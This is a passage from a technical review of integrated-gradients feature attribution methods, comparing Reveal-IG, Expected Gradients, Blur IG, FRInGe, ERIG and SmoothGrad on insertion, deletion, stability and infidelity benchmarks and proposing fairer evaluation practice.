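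With a final width of 1/256, Reveal-IG is practically an average of IG over noise baselines, and it scores 0.124 for positive attributions on ResNet-50 with 500 gradients. So about a quarter of Reveal-IG's lead over Expected Gradients comes from the change to noise baselines together with the larger budget. The other three quarters come from leaving noise on the end point. The comparison doesn't include Expected Gradients with such noise added to its end point, which is the simplest method that might match Reveal-IG.

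### Tests that share a baseline with a method

For a linear model $F = \sum_i w_ix_i$, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. IG from the baseline $b$ gives that pixel $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. If the test replaces pixels with their baseline values, then $r_i = b_i$ and IG predicts every change exactly. Another baseline can therefore score lower on this test even if it is no worse.

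Suppose a linear model has weights $(1, 2)$ and the image is $(0.9, 0.3)$. IG gives $(0.9, 0.6)$ from a black baseline and $(-0.1, -1.4)$ from a white one. The first map correctly shows that blackening the first pixel changes the output most, and the second that whitening the second pixel does. The first map will therefore score better on a test that blackens pixels and the second on a test that whitens them, so neither test can show which baseline is right.

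In both papers, Blur IG's path resembled the way the test removed pixels. Murphy and Shrestha replaced pixels with those of a copy blurred by a Gaussian of width 10, and they started Blur IG's path at the same amount of blur. They had first tried the software's default width of 50, which did worse on every metric. Martino and Tschiatschek also removed pixels by blurring them, though with a different filter. In their main comparison, Blur IG had the best insertion and deletion scores on all six networks, but they warn that the similarity between its path and the test may have helped.

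*Local path integration for attribution* introduced a metric based on the relative difference between insertion and deletion, to reduce the problem of altered images lying outside the training distribution. But if insertion and deletion use the same replacement, a method whose baseline matches that replacement still has an advantage.

Matching IG's baseline to the replacement value used in a test does not guarantee the best score on a nonlinear model. In two of their tests on tabular data, Murphy and Shrestha used the training mean as both the baseline and the replacement value. IG still did worse than KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, on both tests for all three datasets.

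### Changing the reference, the path or the averaging

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on about 1000 images and six networks. Their choice of methods gives a rough idea of which changes to IG matter. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, with pixels ranked by absolute attribution:

| Method | Main change from IG | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | MAS insertion (higher is better) |
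|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | – | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.516 |
| Expected Gradients | Eight baselines from a fixed pool | 0.482 | 0.205 | 0.507 |
| Guided IG | Path | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.551 |
| Blur IG | Path and baseline | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.619 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients near $x$, without a path | 0.582 | 0.144 | 0.562 |
| FRInGe | Path and reference prediction | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.648 |

Averaging over eight baselines makes little difference. Expected Gradients has a better deletion score than IG on all six networks, but a better insertion score on only three, by at most 0.009. This version computes 128 gradients using eight baselines, whereas drawing a new baseline for each gradient would have sampled 128 baselines.

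SmoothGrad beats IG on insertion and deletion for all six networks. It also beats FRInGe on deletion for all six and on insertion for four, though mostly by tiny margins. On these two tests, SmoothGrad does about as well as FRInGe, whose path can take minutes to compute.

FRInGe does better on Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. In the insertion version, if the pixels restored so far hold 60% of the total attribution, the class probability should have recovered about 60% of the way from its value on the blurred image to its value on the original. The score at each step is the recovered fraction minus its distance from the attribution fraction, with a minimum of zero. For example, with 50% recovery and 60% of the attribution restored, the score is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. Of the eleven methods, FRInGe has the best average MAS insertion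 score on five networks, and Blur IG has the best on VGG-19.

FRInGe's lead is clearest on MAS, and this result is more convincing because Martino and Tschiatschek did not use MAS to choose the method's settings. They chose the settings to do well on insertion, deletion and infidelity, using some of the images on which they later reported results. They acknowledge that this is not a test on fresh data.

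Infidelity reveals little here. It adds noise $\delta$ to the image and compares the change in the class score with the change that the map predicts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\Big(\sum_i\delta_i a_i - \big(F(x) - F(x-\delta)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

On ResNet-18, five quite different methods score 0.057 or 0.058. If a map's predicted changes are tiny compared with the real ones, its score is close to the average squared change in output, whatever the map shows. An all-zero map would score exactly that average, and the near-identical results suggest that such a map would have done about as well as the five methods.

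### A deterministic rival

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to stabilise IG without drawing anything at random. Their method, ERIG, follows the straight line and records how much the output changes at each step. It then divides that change among the pixels according to their squared gradients $g_i^2$, using the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} .$$

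A small temperature $\tau$ assigns nearly all of the change to the pixels with the steepest gradients, while a large one divides it almost equally among the pixels. Myana and colleagues recommend $\tau = 3$. The weights sum to 1 at every step, so ERIG satisfies completeness regardless of the number of steps.

ERIG lacks the dummy property. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and $x = (1,1)$, the squared gradients are 1 and 0. At $\tau = 3$, ERIG gives the first pixel 0.58 and the second 0.42, although the second never affects the output. The weights are also always positive, so every pixel gets the same sign at a given step. Unlike a Reveal-IG map, an ERIG map therefore cannot separate pixels that support the output from pixels that oppose it.

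Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with IG, IDGI, Blur IG, Guided IG and SmoothGrad. On insertion and deletion, ERIG performs about as well as IDGI, which makes its weights proportional to the squared gradients. The similarity is unsurprising because these tests depend on how pixels are ranked. When $g_i^2$ is small compared with $\tau$, ERIG adds nearly the same amount to every pixel, which barely affects the ranking, and otherwise ranks pixels much as IDGI does.

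ERIG's largest advantage is in stability. On ResNet-101, the largest change in the map under small perturbations was 0.687 for IG and 0.000086 for ERIG, which is 8000 times smaller. This measure doesn't account for the size of the map. If a 224 by 224 map divides an output change of $\Delta$ equally among its pixels, its Euclidean length is only $\Delta/224$, so it can change very little. A third measure in the same paper compares the change in the map, as a fraction of the map's size, with the change in the image, as a fraction of the image's size. IG scores 30.3 on this measure and ERIG scores 1.07, which is 28 times smaller. This is still a large improvement, but a flat map would do well on this measure too, because its relative change equals the relative change in $\Delta$.

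Myana and colleagues' SmoothGrad results conflict with those of Martino and Tschiatschek. On ResNet-101, Myana and colleagues report a lower insertion score for SmoothGrad (0.183) than for IG (0.395), while Martino and Tschiatschek report a higher one (0.646 against 0.570). The test images and replacement procedures differ, but the treatment of signs may matter most. Martino and Tschiatschek rank pixels by absolute value, while Myana and colleagues describe ranking them by attribution. If Myana and colleagues mean signed attribution, the reversal resembles SmoothGrad's drop in the Reveal-IG benchmark when only positive values are counted.

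### Tabular data

Murphy and Shrestha also trained small networks on data about bicycle rentals, California housing and wine, and explained 1000 test predictions for each dataset. One of their tests introduces features in order from the most positive attribution to the most negative, then in reverse order, and takes the difference between the areas under the two prediction curves. This difference should be large if the attributions have the right signs. Sensitivity-max measures instability, so lower values are better.

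| Method | Signed insertion: bicycles | Housing | Wine | Sensitivity-max: bicycles | Housing | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.819 | 2.229 | 1.371 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.636 | 2.125 | 1.116 | 38.4 | 28.1 | 18.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.010 | 2.348 | 1.505 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.973 | 2.183 | 1.438 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

KernelSHAP has the best signed insertion score on all three datasets. It is also faster than Reveal-IG on the bicycle data, taking a few milliseconds compared with 1.5 seconds. Reveal-IG has the second-best insertion score on the bicycle and wine data but scores below IG on housing. It does better on stability, ranking first on housing and wine and second on bicycles, behind the surrogate method LIME. Expected Gradients does worse than IG on both measures for all three datasets, and the gap is by far the largest on stability.

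### Sampling noise in stability scores

On the bicycle data, Expected Gradients seems six times as unstable as IG, but random sampling may cause much of this instability. Murphy and Shrestha computed Expected Gradients with Captum's GradientSHAP. If GradientSHAP draws new samples for each of the 50 perturbed inputs, the measured instability includes the Monte Carlo error from those draws.

In the two-baseline example for the small function $F = x_1^2x_2$, Monte Carlo error alone would look like more instability than the function really has. With baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally likely, the exact Expected Gradients map moves by at most 0.20 when $x = (1,1)$ moves by 0.1. If the input stays fixed and each map is estimated from 64 fresh draws, the largest difference between the first map and 50 others would average about 0.24.

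A simple inequality also makes the bicycle figure suspicious. For inputs $x$ and $y$, averaging over baselines gives

$$\Big\|\mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{IG}(y,b)-\mathrm{IG}(x,b)\big]\Big\| \le \mathbb{E}_b\big\|\mathrm{IG}(y,b)-\mathrm{IG}(x,b)\big\| .$$

The exact average can't change more than the individual IG maps do on average. So, before rescaling for the size of the map, a true value of 38.4 would require IG from a typical training baseline to be at least six times as unstable as IG from the training mean. That is possible, since training points usually lie further from $x$ than the mean does, but a factor of six would be surprising.

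Sampling noise is therefore a likely but unproven explanation. The paper lists 64 random training points for Expected Gradients but doesn't specify whether the draws stay fixed between calls. It is also unclear whether the software made 64 draws or used the 64 points as a pool for its default of five draws, which would make the noise 3.6 times as large as with 64 draws.

Reusing the same baselines and positions for $x$ and every perturbed copy would remove most of this effect, because the two maps would have nearly the same errors, which would largely cancel. A second score, from repeated runs on the unchanged input, would measure how much a user's map depends on the random seed. Both scores matter to a user, but only the first describes the attribution method itself.

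### An impossibility theorem

Even with a perfect estimate of an averaged attribution, a user may not be able to answer their question. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved that attributions from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity can be no better than guessing for deciding how the output would respond to a change close to $x$. In the worst case, the rate of correct detections is no higher than the rate of false alarms. The result applies to families of models rich enough that a model's behaviour close to $x$ does not determine its behaviour elsewhere.

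One might hope that averaging over many baselines avoids the problem, but it doesn't. Take one feature with $x = 1$ and baselines uniform between 0 and 1, and compare the models

$$F_A(z) = z, \qquad F_B(z) = 1 + (1-z) - 3(1-z)^2 .$$

$F_A$ and $F_B$ both equal 1 at $x$ and average 1/2 over the baselines, so expected completeness fixes the attribution at 1/2 for each. But a small increase in the feature raises $F_A$ and lowers $F_B$, so one cannot infer even the direction of the effect from the attribution.

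Expected Gradients and stick-breaking routes are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. Breaking one of the conditions doesn't necessarily make a method better. Guided IG isn't linear, but with a single feature it still gives $F(x) - F(b)$ and no other information about the slope at $x$. SmoothGrad, which isn't complete, does distinguish the two models above because it averages slopes near $x$.

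One reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may not behave that badly. A limit on curvature is enough to change the answer in the one-feature example. For uniform baselines, integration by parts gives an attribution of $\int_0^1 zF'(z)\,dz$. If the slope at $x$ is zero or negative and the second derivative is never below $-K$, then $F'(z) \le K(1-z)$, so the attribution is at most

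$$K\int_0^1 z(1-z)\,dz = \frac{K}{6}.$$

An attribution of 1/2 therefore proves that the slope is positive whenever $K$ is below 3, but for $F_B$, $K$ is 6. Usually nobody knows a useful bound of this kind for a large network, and the slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly.

Another reply is that attributions divide up the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over the baselines, and explaining that difference does not require the slope at $x$. But this defence limits what the map can support. For example, the map may not show a bank customer whether a slightly higher income would change a loan decision, because that depends on the model's output near the present income. Running the model with the higher income answers the question directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such evaluations once the user has defined the question.

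### A fairer comparison

A fairer image benchmark could give every method 500 gradients per image. IG would use 500 steps, Expected Gradients 500 single draws from a large training set, and Reveal-IG its usual 50 steps with ten draws each. The benchmark should also include Expected Gradients with noise baselines, with and without noise on the end point. If the version with end-point noise matched Reveal-IG, the noise would explain the gain and the narrowing probe would not be essential.

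Comparing methods at equal gradient counts would still leave out some computation, such as running the extra network that a diffusion path needs and the classifier runs that score candidates in best-of-T selection. Running times on the same hardware would include both.

Comparisons should run each random method several times with different seeds. The intervals in the Reveal-IG benchmark reflect differences between images, and they are narrow because the benchmark averages over 1000 images. This averaging does not stop Monte Carlo error from worsening the average score, because the error adds noise to the pixel ranking in every image. Plotting the score against the number of draws would show this effect. As draws increase, the score should level off for methods that average them, but it can keep improving for methods that select the best of T draws.

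All methods should also explain the same images, so that the benchmark can report a paired interval, based on the per-image differences. On ResNet-50, Expected Gradients leads IG by 0.010 on positive attributions, with an interval of about $\pm 0.007$ if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. If images that are easy for one method are also easy for the other, as seems likely, the paired interval would be narrower.

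Researchers should choose noise levels, temperatures and other settings on images not used for the final scores, and put the same effort into tuning every method. The final scores should include at least one metric that was not used to tune any method's settings or select its map. For insertion and deletion, researchers should report results for black, blurred and training-image replacements separately, with signed and absolute rankings side by side. An average over the three replacements would hide whether a method wins only when the replacement resembles its own baseline.
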